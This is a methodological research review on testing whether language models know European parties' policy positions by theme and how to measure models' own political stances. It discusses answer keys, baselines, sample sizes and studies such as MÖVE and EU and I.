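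Finding the right text automatically is much harder than using it. Web search added about three points for Mixtral and eight for Mistral 7B. Chalkidis also searched only the manifestos of the seven European-level parties and retrieved the three paragraphs closest to each statement. Mixtral scored 84% on those parties with no help, 86% with web search, 88% with the manifesto paragraphs and 92% with the experts' quotations. The retrieved paragraphs were not always relevant. So if web search doesn't improve a theme's score, the model could still lack the necessary knowledge, because the search may not have found the party's position.

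Mixtral might know more than its first answer shows, so in another version it had to summarize the party and guess its stance, without any outside text, before choosing an option. This raised accuracy from 82% to about 84%, so this method brought out little unused knowledge.

Missing knowledge may still explain low scores in more recent models, at least when a test includes minor parties. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations*, asked 39 models for 4,788 Wahl-O-Mat positions of 64 German parties, without supplying any text. The two best models scored 67.1%, while always answering "agree" would score 47.5%. Their test is harder than the EU and I ones because "neutral" is a possible correct answer and the positions go back to 2013. Larger models did not always score higher. OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini tied for first place, ahead of the full GPT-4o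 at 62.4%.

### Answering from reputation

Reputation is difficult to detect because it so often gives the right answer. Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping (A)Ideology*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the names and countries of two European parties at a time and asked which was more right-wing. They repeated this for every possible pair in each of nine election years and turned the results into scores with a Bradley–Terry model. That method gives each party a score s, chosen so that the probability of the model naming party A over party B is

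e^(s of A) ÷ (e^(s of A) + e^(s of B))

Di Leo and colleagues then compared the scores with three other measures of left and right. The scores agreed best with the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists place parties on policy scales, with a correlation of 0.78 for 2009. The scores agreed less with voters' placements and least with scores based on the parties' manifestos. They conclude that the model captures the "reputational, rather than policy-based" side of a party's position.

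The evidence for that conclusion is suggestive. Voters and experts also judge parties partly by reputation, so a model that learned from public discussion should resemble them. But there are several ways to turn a manifesto into a left-right score, and one alternative the team tried agreed with GPT-3.5 almost as well as the experts did. The weak match with manifestos may therefore be partly due to the usual scoring method.

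A model that relies on a party's reputation can also exaggerate the party's position. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) compared models' placements of the US parties with those of human respondents. The models got the parties roughly right on specific topics but tended to make them look more polarised than the respondents did. On a yes-or-no question, exaggeration doesn't make the answer wrong for a party with a firm position, but it can for a party that mildly favours something its allies oppose.

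Mixtral's answer about Fratelli d'Italia, the Italian right-wing party, shows reputation overriding the evidence. The question was whether the EU should admit Ukraine. The quotation in the prompt expressed support for Ukraine's "legitimate European aspirations", and the key records complete agreement. Mixtral chose complete disagreement and gave the party's euroscepticism as the reason. Without the quotation, after writing its own summary of the party, it had correctly chosen agreement. Something similar happened with Die Linke. The quotation defended European integration as a political success, and Mixtral still answered that the party tends to disagree that integration is a good thing. (Chalkidis's table gives Die Linke 100% with the text supplied, which this example contradicts, so the perfect scores in that table may not be exact.)

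More recent models seem to follow clear text even when it clashes with a party's image. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash on the larger parties in the 2025 German and Dutch elections. In one condition, they kept the party's name but replaced its explanation with the position of an ideologically distant party. The models' average score, which combines faithfulness to the text with neutrality and suitable caution, stayed within one point of its normal 97%. This version of the test was easy because every passage opened by stating the position outright. When the team rewrote the passages so that they revealed no position, the models often inferred one anyway, and the score fell to 85%.

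Replacing party names with labels such as "Party A" can help show whether a name influences the answers. When they did this with the vague passages, faithfulness and caution improved slightly for most German parties, as expected if the models had been filling gaps from reputation. But for BSW, a party founded only in 2024, the scores of GPT-5.4 and Qwen fell. Other language models graded all these answers with no human check, so small differences deserve little weight.

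### Leaning towards one answer

People who answer surveys tend to agree with whatever the question proposes. Direct tests don't support a similar general tendency in language models, although Llama 2's environmental scores are close to what a constant answer would produce.

For *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) gave five models the same questions in several forms. A neutral version offered two labels, such as "valid" and "void" for a contract clause. Other versions were "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" In English, changing the neutral question to a yes-or-no question made every model choose the negative answer 31% to 203% more often. Four of the five also answered "no" more often to the "disagree" version, where "no" means that the clause is valid, so they favoured the word regardless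 of its meaning. There was no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

All the texts were legal documents, so the size of the effect may be quite different for party positions. EU and I tests also usually offer five lettered options instead of "yes" and "no". Braun mentions an earlier study by Tjuatja and colleagues that found no consistent lean in either direction in models of Llama 2's generation. A researcher with a suspicious theme score should therefore check for any habitual answer, including "disagree" and "neutral". To do this, they can write an opposite for each statement and count how often the model gives both versions the same answer for the same party.

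### Knowing the order but not the position

Scoring only agreement and disagreement can hide partial knowledge. Suppose a model has learned that the CDU is less supportive of green taxes than Die Grünen. If it is asked only about the CDU, it has to turn that comparison into a yes or a no, and it can easily give the wrong answer.

Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, tested for this kind of gap. They asked seven models, including Claude Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, about four Japanese and four South Korean parties on ten issues. The answer key came from the Manifesto Project, whose coders divide each manifesto into short statements and sort them by subject. An issue with less than 1% of the manifesto counts as not a stated priority, and one with more than 10% counts as a core priority, with two levels in between.

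These levels measure emphasis, not stance. A party may write at length about a policy to reject it. The percentages below therefore can't be compared with position accuracy on EU and I, but contrasting the two kinds of question is useful.

| Task | Models correct (%) | Best fixed answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Name the party that emphasises an issue most, out of four | 58.1 | 22.2 |
| Name the party that emphasises it least | 48.3 | 27.8 |
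| Place one party at the right level, out of four | 22.4 | 37.9 |
| Place one party within one level of the right one | 58.8 | 80.7 |

The models did clearly better than the fixed answer when they compared parties, but worse than it when they placed one party on its own. Their separate placements were systematically too high. They called an issue a moderate or core priority 72% of the time, when the manifestos justified it only 34% of the time. Because they overstated nearly everything, they mostly kept the parties in the right order. In the 36 cases where a model's separate placements ranked one party highest, that party was the correct one 53% of the time, about as often as when the researchers asked for the comparison directly.

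Attia and Chudziak also separated issues that divide the parties from issues that don't. On six issues, including environmental protection, the manifestos differed substantially, and the models picked the party that emphasized the issue most 70% of the time, against 25% for guessing. On three others, such as welfare, the parties all gave the issue about the same emphasis, and the models were right 34% of the time, too close to 25% to rule out chance. One would expect this if the models' knowledge came from political commentators, who often discuss which party cares more about the environment but have little reason to rank parties that hardly differ. On both kinds of issue, the models placed parties less accurately than a fixed answer would have.

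Supplying the facts raised exact placement from 22.4% to 95.6%. The prompt contained the four parties' levels, so the models had little to do except copy the right one. The result shows that they understood the scale and that the scoring worked, but it doesn't prove that they had only lacked knowledge. As Attia and Chudziak acknowledge, it can't rule out that a model has a rough idea of a party's emphasis and fails to translate it into one of four levels.

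The results exclude the tenth issue, "economic goals", because its name was misleading. Manifesto Project coders use that category only for general economic statements that fit nowhere else, so a party with a detailed economic programme scores low on it. The models confidently called it a core priority for such parties. Anyone who took the label at face value would have wrongly attributed the mismatch to the models rather than to the answer key.

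The models could also decline to answer, which helps to distinguish a model that lacks the information from one that has it wrong. Claude Sonnet declined 54% of the placement questions and Mistral Large declined 1%. The two models surely don't differ that much in knowledge, so rarely declining is weak evidence that a model has the facts.

To test stance on a theme that scores low, a researcher could ask the model whether each of two parties supports green taxes, and which of the two favours them more. If the model gets the positions wrong but the comparison right, it has some information about the parties but draws the line between support and opposition in the wrong place.

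### When the key itself is in doubt

Two reasonable answer keys can differ on the environment. Corti and Siraj (2026), in *How Green Is Your Manifesto?*, had three language models score the sentences of 41 manifestos from the 2024 European election. The scale ran from 0, for a party that opposes environmental protection, to 5, for one that puts it at the centre of its programme. They compared the averages with the Chapel Hill experts' scores for 25 of the parties.

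The two measures put the parties in much the same order, with rank correlations of 0.82 for environmental protection and 0.86 for climate change. But the manifestos scored greener than the experts' judgments, by 0.74 points on environmental protection and 0.83 on climate change. Corti and Siraj interpret the gap mainly as the difference between what parties promise and what they do, but concede that their method may have created part of it. The gap on environmental protection was 0.48 points when Claude did the scoring and 0.87 with GPT-4o or Gemini, although all three read the same sentences.

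A shift of this size hardly matters for Die Grünen, but it could matter a great deal for Christian-democratic parties, whose manifestos scored between 3.0 and 3.3, near the middle of the scale. EU and I's coders start from the manifesto, so they may record such a party as tending to agree with a green policy that experts would expect it to resist in office. A model that had learned the experts' view would then lose marks for an answer that many political scientists would defend. This might explain some of Llama 2's environmental errors on centre-right parties when it was given only their names, but not why the errors persisted when it was given the quotations.

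The choice of statements also matters. The AfD's manifesto scored 1.65 on environmental protection and 0.29 on climate change, so a questionnaire about nature conservation could place the party quite differently from one about carbon taxes.

A single quotation can cast doubt on a recorded position. One 2024 statement proposed that the EU should take responsibility for patrolling its borders against illegal immigration. The key records the far-right Identity and Democracy party as tending to disagree, while Mixtral answered that the party completely agrees. In the supporting quotation, the party insists that only nation states have borders, but then asks for enough money for Frontex, the EU's border agency, to protect "our external borders". The key's answer is defensible, but an answer that the party agrees less strongly than Mixtral said would be defensible too.

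### One error, five explanations

The 2024 questionnaire asked whether gender quotas, such as a minimum share of positions for women, should be welcomed. According to the key, the CDU tends to agree. Given only the party's name, Mixtral answered that the CDU tends to disagree because the party generally prefers voluntary measures.

A lean towards "agree" can't explain the error, since "agree" was the correct answer. A lean towards "disagree" could in principle, but Mixtral switched to agreement when given relevant text, and it correctly reported that the AfD agrees with restricting immigration. Reversing the statement would show whether such a lean caused the error.

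Missing knowledge is a good explanation for Mixtral's wrong answer about the CDU. The quotation in the answer key describes the decision by the party's 2022 conference to introduce a women's quota in stages, rising to half the seats on district boards by mid-2025. Mixtral answered correctly when the prompt included that quotation, and also when a web search found a news report about the planned quota. When asked to first write down what it knew about the CDU, it didn't mention the decision and repeated the wrong answer.

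The CDU's reputation explains the form of Mixtral's wrong answer, which attributed to the party the standard conservative objections that quotas undermine appointment on merit and stigmatise the women they help. Even Mixtral's correct answer began with the statement that the party usually prefers to avoid quotas. Unlike Fratelli d'Italia's reputation, however, the CDU's did not override the text.

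The position was also hard to predict. A well-informed person who had missed the 2022 decision might well have guessed that a Christian-democratic party opposes quotas. Nobody has reported how accurately people answer this question, but it would be easy to test by asking a few dozen politically informed Germans to answer from memory.

The key is somewhat debatable, because its quotation covers only the CDU's own boards and a 2021 law on women in leadership positions in business and the public service, while the statement is about quotas in general. A strict coder might have chosen "neutral", and a two-sided score would then have left the question out. But the quotation is hard to read as opposition, so Mixtral's first answer would still have been wrong.

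The most likely explanation is that Mixtral did not have the 2022 decision available and relied on the party's reputation instead. This could be tested by asking Mixtral, without supplying any text, what the CDU's 2022 conference decided about women's quotas. If Mixtral can describe the decision but still reports that the CDU opposes quotas, it has the information and is answering from the party's reputation despite it.

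## Running the comparison on current models

The Llama 2 test is easy to repeat on a newer model, but it requires several careful choices before the first question is sent. Some of these choices can change a theme's score more than switching models would.

### Choosing an answer key

Party positions can come from the parties' own replies, from experts or from votes in parliament.

The parties' own replies are the easiest benchmark to defend, because nobody has to interpret a manifesto. The voting advice applications Wahl-O-Mat and StemWijzer publish them for Germany and the Netherlands, and Peters and colleagues used both for the 2025 elections. But the replies are online in the exact wording a researcher will use, so a model may have memorised old ones. A party can also leave out its reasons, which matters for a follow-up grounding test. BSW gave none for 21 of its 38 answers in 2025.

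Expert coding, as in EU and I, covers parties that never reply and applies the same statements in every EU country. The choice of source probably matters most on the environment. Corti and Siraj's manifesto scores came within one standard deviation (roughly, the usual spread of expert opinion) of the experts' scores for 57% of parties on environmental protection and only 39% on climate change.

Roll-call votes record what politicians did, which may differ from what they told voters. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) uses 27,770 individual votes by 710 members on 47 proposals from 2024. But 77% of those votes were in favour, so a model that always predicted "for" would be right 77% of the time. The dataset also has a gap on immigration, because it includes only votes that had their own press release and debate, which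 excluded the whole package on migration and asylum.

For a breakdown by theme, I expect most researchers will do best to use the parties' own replies, and expert coding for countries where parties don't reply.

If both kinds of answer key cover the same party and statement, scoring the model against each shows how much of its measured error depends on which key is used.

A test that includes every party on the ballot will produce lower scores than one limited to large parties, so results for large and small parties should appear separately. Attia and Chudziak tested only the four largest parties in each country because they had found in a pilot that models had little information about minor ones. Peters and colleagues included parties with more than five seats or more than 3% of the vote.

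### How many statements a theme needs

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% on immigration and 70% on the environment. The standard formula for comparing two percentages gives the number of answers needed on each theme to detect that gap:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. If the two accuracies are 0.8 and 0.7, n is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01, or about 290.

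This assumes that the answers are independent, but answers about 15 parties on the same statement are not independent. If their correlation is 0.3, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means always right or wrong together, the required number of answers grows by a factor of 1 + (15 − 1) × 0.3 = 5.2. That makes about 1,510 answers, or 101 statements for each theme.

| True accuracy on the two themes | Independent answers per theme | Answers with 15 parties per statement | Statements per theme |
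|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 70% | 290 | 1,510 | 101 |
| 80% and 60% | 78 | 408 | 28 |
| 80% and 50% | 36 | 186 | 13 |

The 0.3 is an assumption and should be replaced with an estimate from a pilot run. Detecting the ten-point gap would take 47 statements per theme if the value were 0.1, and 290 if it were 1.

Adding parties hardly reduces the number of statements the test needs. With 30 parties per statement instead of 15, it would still need 94 statements per theme, and no number of parties would bring that below about 87. So the 284 parties in EU and I don't make up for its having only 30 statements.

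No single questionnaire has anywhere near 101 statements on one theme. The 2025 StemWijzer had 30 statements across all themes, and Wahl-O-Mat has 38. The Swiss application smartvote had 60 policy questions in 2023, about five on each of 12 topics.

Pooling statements from several elections is the obvious remedy. Batzner and colleagues took their 418 statements from ten German state elections and one federal election. If those were split evenly among ten themes, each theme would have about 42. With the six parties in their analysis and the same correlation of 0.3, that would be enough to distinguish 80% from about 62%.

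A benchmark can have many party positions but too few statements to compare themes precisely. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), the main paper on a benchmark for the German public sector, takes 4,788 party positions from four federal elections. Each election has 38 statements, so there are only 152 in total. If these were split into ten themes, with about 31 parties per statement, the smallest detectable difference between themes would be roughly that between 80% and 54% accuracy. The set by Batzner and colleagues has about 2,500 positions for its six parties, roughly half as many, but would separate themes better because it has nearly three times as many statements.

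If the pooled statements include some from state elections, the prompt for those has to give the state and the year as well as the party, because the position belongs to the party's branch in that state. Two people should also sort the statements into themes before anyone sees the model's answers. Each statement should go in only one theme, to avoid the overlap in the Llama 2 table.

### Balancing and rewording the statements

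About half the statements in each theme should be ones that left-wing parties tend to support, and the other half ones that right-wing parties tend to support, so that a model's habit of agreeing with statements favours neither side.

Wahl-O-Mat includes statements worded both for and against green positions. One says that air traffic should be taxed more, which green parties support. Another, from 2025, says that new heating systems should still be allowed to run entirely on fossil fuels. The CDU and the liberal FDP agree, but *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* reports that Wahl.Chat gave the opposite answer for both parties. Its reply on the FDP cited the party's support for climate-friendly heating and treated permission to use fossil fuels as if it meant using nothing else. A set of purely pro-green statements could easily miss this kind of error.

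Balance protects only the averages. To catch habitual answers to single statements, the test should also include the opposite of each statement and give credit only if the model answers both correctly. A model that always gives the same answer then scores 0%, and one that guesses at random scores 25%. The opposite of "Air traffic should be taxed more" should be "Air traffic should not be taxed more", even though "Air traffic should be taxed less" is less clumsy, because a party that wants the tax left alone would reject both "more" and "less".

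Rewording a question can also change the answer, as it sometimes did with Wahl.Chat. When a question about facial recognition at railway stations included a neutral option, the answer was that the AfD rejects the practice. Without that option, the answer was that the AfD wants modern surveillance technology, which could include facial recognition. Such direct contradictions were rare, though some answers also changed when the researchers repeated a question on another day.

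Repeating each question a few times shows how stable the answers are. Batzner and colleagues asked each question ten times. Kreutner and colleagues asked three times and got the same vote in all three runs in 87.1% of cases. The MÖVE team asked about each party position once. Repeats and rewordings should be averaged within each statement before any further calculation. Shuffling the answer options is also worthwhile, because Attia and Chudziak note that their order has shifted models' political choices in earlier work.

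### Neutral answers and dodges

The rule for neutral answers can matter more than the choice of model. Only 5.5% of Wahl.Chat's answers were the opposite of the party's own. The other mismatches, about 20% of all answers, had a neutral answer on one side. Those figures support three quite different scores:

- Counting every mismatch as an error gives 75%.
- Giving half credit when only one of the two is neutral, as Wahl-O-Mat does when it matches voters with parties, gives about 85%.
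- Leaving out every case with a neutral answer gives roughly 93%, assuming the tool and the party were rarely neutral together.

Half credit suits a voter looking for the nearest party, but in a test of knowledge it rewards noncommittal answers. In the MÖVE answer key, 47.5% of positions are "agree", 39.7% "disagree" and 12.8% "neutral". With half credit, a model that always answered "neutral" would score 56%, compared with 54% for one that always answered "agree".

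Dropping neutral positions avoids this but also makes the test easier, because neutral positions seem to be the hardest to get right. In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer as particular people would, including respondents to a US election survey. The models were worst at predicting neutral answers, which right-leaning respondents gave most often. Excluding those answers raised scores for every group, but scores were still higher for the left than for the right. A left-right accuracy gap can therefore depend partly on how many neutral positions each side has.

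A test of whether models know party positions should count evasive answers and refusals separately from neutral answers. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) gives an example in which a GPT model, asked whether Germany's SPD wants the EU to allow more genetically modified plants, replied that the party's position "can vary" because views within it differ. That reply doesn't report a neutral position, and counting it as neutral would give the model credit whenever the party happened to be neutral. Batzner and colleagues recorded refusals as neutral, which is reasonable when the question is about the model's own view.

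The safest course is to publish the three-way score and the two-sided score for each theme, along with the share of questions the model didn't answer.

### Language, web search and dates

Asking in the language of the answer key avoids translation errors, and the MÖVE prompts are in German for a German key. Asking in English makes it easier to compare countries. When Peters and colleagues had models answer in English about German parties, little changed apart from the tone. However, their prompts contained the party's position, so language might matter more when a model has to answer from memory. Running a sample of statements in both languages would show whether language matters for a given model.

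Web search should be off if the aim is to find out what a model has learned, and on if the aim is to find out what answers users get. With search on, the model may simply find the party's published Wahl-O-Mat answer. That is a good result for the user, but it doesn't show how well the model answers questions that aren't in any questionnaire. Saving the list of pages the model opened makes it possible to check whether it found a published answer.

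In a test of knowledge, it makes sense to report positions from before and after the end of a model's training separately. GPT-4o mini came out in July 2024, so it could not have learned the replies that parties gave for the February 2025 election and could only infer them from older positions. Kreutner and colleagues wanted their models to have to infer, so they chose Llama 3 models, whose training ended before the first vote in the dataset.

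The write-up should also include the exact model version, the run dates and the reasoning setting. Having the largest Llama model reason in writing before it voted raised its score in the parliamentary test from 0.772 to 0.793.

### Scoring each theme against a baseline

Each theme needs its own constant-answer baseline, because the mix of positions differs from theme to theme. The calculation is to score "always agree", "always disagree" and, if it counts as an answer, "always neutral", and keep the highest. Accuracy then converts into the share of the possible improvement that the model achieved:

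(accuracy − baseline) ÷ (100 − baseline)

The best models in MÖVE got (67.1 − 47.5) ÷ 52.5, or 37%, of the way from the score of a fixed answer to a perfect score.

A stricter baseline gives every party the answer that most parties gave to that statement. A model can beat it only by telling parties apart. An even stricter baseline gives each left-wing party the most common answer on the left and each right-wing party the most common answer on the right. Only the margin by which a model beats this baseline is evidence that it knows the positions of individual parties and not just how the left and right usually answer.

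The European Parliament test shows how much a baseline can change the interpretation of a model's score. Kreutner and colleagues told each model which politician to imitate and showed it speeches from the debate with the speakers' names removed. They used a weighted F1 score to measure how well it predicted votes. For each type of vote, F1 combines the share of the model's predictions that were right with the share of actual votes that it correctly predicted, and the weighted version averages these scores by how common each type was. The best model scored 0.793, compared with 0.666 for always predicting "for".

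| Political group | Best model | Always "for" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left (GUE/NGL) | 0.711 | 0.521 | +0.190 |
| Social democrats (S&D) | 0.924 | 0.909 | +0.015 |
| Greens/EFA | 0.867 | 0.768 | +0.099 |
| Liberals (Renew) | 0.900 | 0.901 | −0.001 |
| Centre right (EPP) | 0.804 | 0.762 | +0.042 |
| Conservatives (ECR) | 0.592 | 0.283 | +0.309 |
| Far right (ID) | 0.529 | 0.135 | +0.394 |

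The model's raw scores were highest for the social democrats and liberals, but those groups voted "for" almost every time, and the model scored barely higher than always guessing "for" would have. It improved on that guess most for the two groups with the lowest scores. Even this comparison overstates how well the model did on the far right. Always guessing "for" scored 0.135 for ID, which implies that its members voted "for" only about 30% of the time, so "always against" would probably be a much better fixed guess.

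Kreutner and colleagues also tried a simple rule that gives each group the position of its own spokesperson, judged from the tone of the speech. This much cruder method scored 0.762, achieving most of the model's lead over the fixed answer, although it used information about which group each speech came from.

The model predicted "for" too often, partly because about 67% of the speeches in the prompt favoured the proposal. When the researchers replaced the speeches with ones arguing the opposite, the model leaned slightly towards "against" instead. Anyone who adds background text to a question about party positions should check which side the text favours.

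### What MÖVE found

The top models scored close together in the MÖVE ranking, published in June 2026 and again in the August companion paper by Dalerci and colleagues. DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o mini shared first place, just ahead of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B at 66.7% and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B at 66.3%. The tenth-placed model scored 60.1%.

Some lower-scoring models did worse than always giving the same answer would. The median for small European models was 31.2%, about what random guessing among three options would give. Medium-sized and large European models had medians of around 59%. European models did no better than American or Chinese ones on these German questions.

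All of the top ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so the published average of 67.1% is not a fair estimate of how accurately the strongest current models report party positions. It also combines very different tasks, such as recalling the CDU's position from 2025 and recalling a tiny party's position from 2013.

### Theme scores for newer models

No one appears to have published how accurately a model released in 2025 or 2026 reports party positions on each theme. MÖVE reports one overall figure per model, and Peters and colleagues break their results down by party. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) tests which party Gemini 3 Flash recommends to voters, not how accurately it reports party positions.

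The best hint about how well 2026 models recall party positions comes from a condition in which Peters and colleagues removed the party's text from the prompt. GPT-5.4 declined to answer every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash usually pointed out that the evidence was missing but often answered anyway, and 93% of Claude's answers and 79% of Qwen's matched the party's position. These figures cover only the questions the models answered, which may well have been the easier ones. Still, they suggest that Claude recalls the positions of large German parties far better than one would expect from the MÖVE scores.

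In the parliamentary test, Llama 3, an older model, tended to overestimate the conservative ECR group's support for environmental rules. It predicted that the group would support rules on fluorinated gases and the energy performance of buildings, but the group opposed both. It often made the opposite error with the far-right ID group, predicting opposition to rules on ozone-depleting substances and on consumer information for the green transition, both of which the group supported. Averaging results across right-wing groups would partly hide these errors because they run in opposite directions.

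Several teams have released data that would support a proper breakdown.

| Source | What it offers | What a theme test would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Peters and colleagues | 485 positions from the 2025 German and Dutch elections | Themes, and a run without the party's text |
| Berdoz and colleagues | Wahl-O-Mat from 2021 to 2025, EU and I 2024, and smartvote 2023 | Themes for the German data; smartvote already has 12 topics, but its answers come from candidates |
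| Dalerci and colleagues | Code for testing models on 4,788 Wahl-O-Mat positions | Themes, and a separate score for each election |
| Kreutner and colleagues | Predicted and actual positions of seven groups on 47 proposals | Votes on migration, and a newer model |

The pooled Wahl-O-Mat data are the best place to start. A run would take 2,880 questions, with 40 statements on immigration and 40 on the environment, six parties, two opposite wordings and three repeats. If the correlation within statements is near 0.3, that would be enough to detect a gap of about 18 points between the two themes, smaller than the 28-point gap published for Llama 2.

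## Measuring the model's own stance on each theme

A run like that shows how well a model reports parties' positions, but not which side the model itself takes. To measure the model's own stance, researchers have to ask it about the policy without mentioning any party.

They also need a separate score for each theme, because an overall score can't show whether a model's lean comes from climate policy, migration or taxes. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave several open models the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements for the 2025 election and used each model's agreement with the parties to place it on the left-right seating plan of the German parliament. All of the models scored left of centre, from an average of 9% for the smallest to 22% for the largest, on a scale where 100% would give every seat to Die Linke. The overall score also depends on a single wording of each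 statement. One model, Simplescaling S1, answered "neutral" to 21 of the 38 statements in German and to none of them in English.

Overall distances to parties have a similar weakness. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compares six models with the eight main Swedish parties on 97 propositions. All six were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, but no difference between parties was statistically significant for any model. Claude, for example, was 1.48 from the Social Democrats and 1.79 from the furthest party, out of a possible 4.

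### Turning 2,160 answers into one stance

Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, developed the most thorough method for measuring stance by theme. They collected 239 statements from voting advice applications in Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Switzerland. Three annotators sorted the statements into eight policy issues taken from the Swiss application smartvote. The environment has 32 statements, migration 16, liberal society 44 and liberal economic policy 55, with some statements counting towards several issues. The test of Llama 2's party knowledge had only two statements each on the environment and immigration.

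Each statement is given to the model in six versions to make sure that its answer doesn't depend on the wording. For "Air traffic is to be taxed more heavily", these are the original, three paraphrases, a negation with "not", and a reversal that changes the meaning without "not", for example by replacing "more" with "less". Each version goes into 12 instructions, which include both orders of the answer options. Some have the model say whether it agrees or disagrees, others whether the proposal is beneficial or harmful. The model answers every combination 30 times because its replies vary between runs, which gives 6 × 12 × 30 = 2,160 answers per statement.

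In the 2024 study, a statement counted only if the model passed every check. The model had to favour one side clearly across the 30 runs, keep its answer when the paraphrase or the order of the options changed, and switch sides when the statement was negated or reversed. The last check was the hardest. Six students who took a similar test didn't always switch sides either, but they switched much more consistently than Llama 2 70B, the largest open model in the study.

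A later study by two of the same researchers and others, described below, uses a simple average for the score:

stance on an issue = (a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + … + aₙrₙ) ÷ n

Here n is the number of statements on the issue that the model answered. For each statement, a is +1 if agreeing with it supports the policy and −1 if agreeing opposes it. The model's response r runs from −1 for consistent disagreement to +1 for consistent agreement. A final score of +1 means consistent support for the policy, −1 means consistent opposition, and a score near 0 means the answers are mixed.

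Suppose the environment had just three statements, and r is the share of answers in favour minus the share against.

| Statement | Answers in favour | r | a | a × r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax air traffic more heavily | 90% | +0.8 | +1 | +0.8 |
| Promote organic farming over conventional farming | 75% | +0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Keep allowing new cars with combustion engines | 40% | −0.2 | −1 | +0.2 |

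The model's stance on environmental protection is then 1.5 ÷ 3 = +0.5, a moderately consistent preference for it.

A model that tends to agree with statements can appear to have such a preference. Of the 32 environmental statements, 24 favour protection and 8 oppose it, so a model that agreed with every original wording would score (24 − 8) ÷ 32 = +0.5. Including the negated and reversed versions, with their answers counted with the opposite sign, removes most of this error and lowers that model's score to +0.17. On migration, where the statements split eight to eight, it would score 0. A small positive score is therefore weaker evidence of a real stance on the environment than on migration.

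The 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest because the newest models tested were GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and their contemporaries. The medium-sized and large models supported a bigger welfare state and a liberal society, and took no clear stance on migration. But most of them also favoured law and order, and they leaned slightly towards free-market economics. Ceron and colleagues concluded that the models had political biases on particular issues but no consistent worldview.

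### The politics of the training data

Models may learn these stances from their training data. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined about 1.4 million documents from the training data of three open model families, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. Two language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

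| Training data | Used for | Left (%) | Right (%) | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining OLMo 3 | 3.84 | 2.17 | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.06 | 1.85 | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining Falcon 2 | 3.13 | 1.38 | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia | 4.46 | 1.75 | 2.55 |
| Example conversations | Fine-tuning OLMo 3 | 2.27 | 0.36 | 6.29 |
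| Preferred and rejected replies | Preference training of OLMo 3 | 1.88 | 0.42 | 4.47 |

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers use the last two datasets later to turn the model into a chat assistant. These datasets have less political content, but that content is much more lopsided.

The true imbalance may be larger. On a set of American news articles labelled by people, the two models identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and labelled most of the ones they missed as neutral. Of the documents the researchers could match to a news outlet, between 80% and 86% came from left-leaning outlets. This is weaker evidence of an imbalance than it seems, because 74 of the 94 outlets on their list (79%) were classed as left-leaning.

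Another language model then judged whether each document supported or opposed each of the eight policies. The score for a dataset is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by their sum. The table below compares the models' usual stance with the scores for RefinedWeb, calculated from the published counts. Some column headings in those counts name older datasets, so the scores may differ slightly from the ones used for the paper's main results. The last column shows how well two people agreed when judging documents on each issue.

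| Policy | Models' own stance | Score of RefinedWeb | Human agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | Support | +0.59 | 0.89 |
| Liberal society | Support | +0.52 | 0.55 |
| Expanded social welfare | Support | +0.36 | 0.62 |
| Open foreign policy | Support | +0.21 | 0.54 |
| Restrictive migration policy | Oppose | −0.09 | 0.80 |
| Law and order | Very weak | −0.13 | 0.66 |
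| Restrictive financial policy | Oppose | −0.41 | 0.48 |
| Liberal economic policy | Oppose | −0.49 | 0.70 |

Pythia, the main exception, slightly favoured restricting migration and was undecided on foreign policy and public finances. The other models opposed free-market economics, which the 2024 models had mildly favoured, and restrictions on migration, on which the 2024 models had been neutral. The two studies used different models and kept different answers, so these differences aren't clear evidence of a change over time, but they are still a good reason not to apply an old stance score to a new model.

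### What a correlation over eight issues can show

The models' stances correlated with the stances in the data at 0.88 on average, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The average covers seven model-dataset pairs, five of them from the OLMo 3 family. The correlations ranged from 0.66 for Pythia, which gave many unusable answers, to 0.96 for the fine-tuned OLMo 3.

Each correlation is calculated from only eight points, one per issue. For Falcon 2, which also had a correlation of 0.88, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98. The relationship is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it could be anything from moderate to almost perfect. Pythia's interval includes zero.

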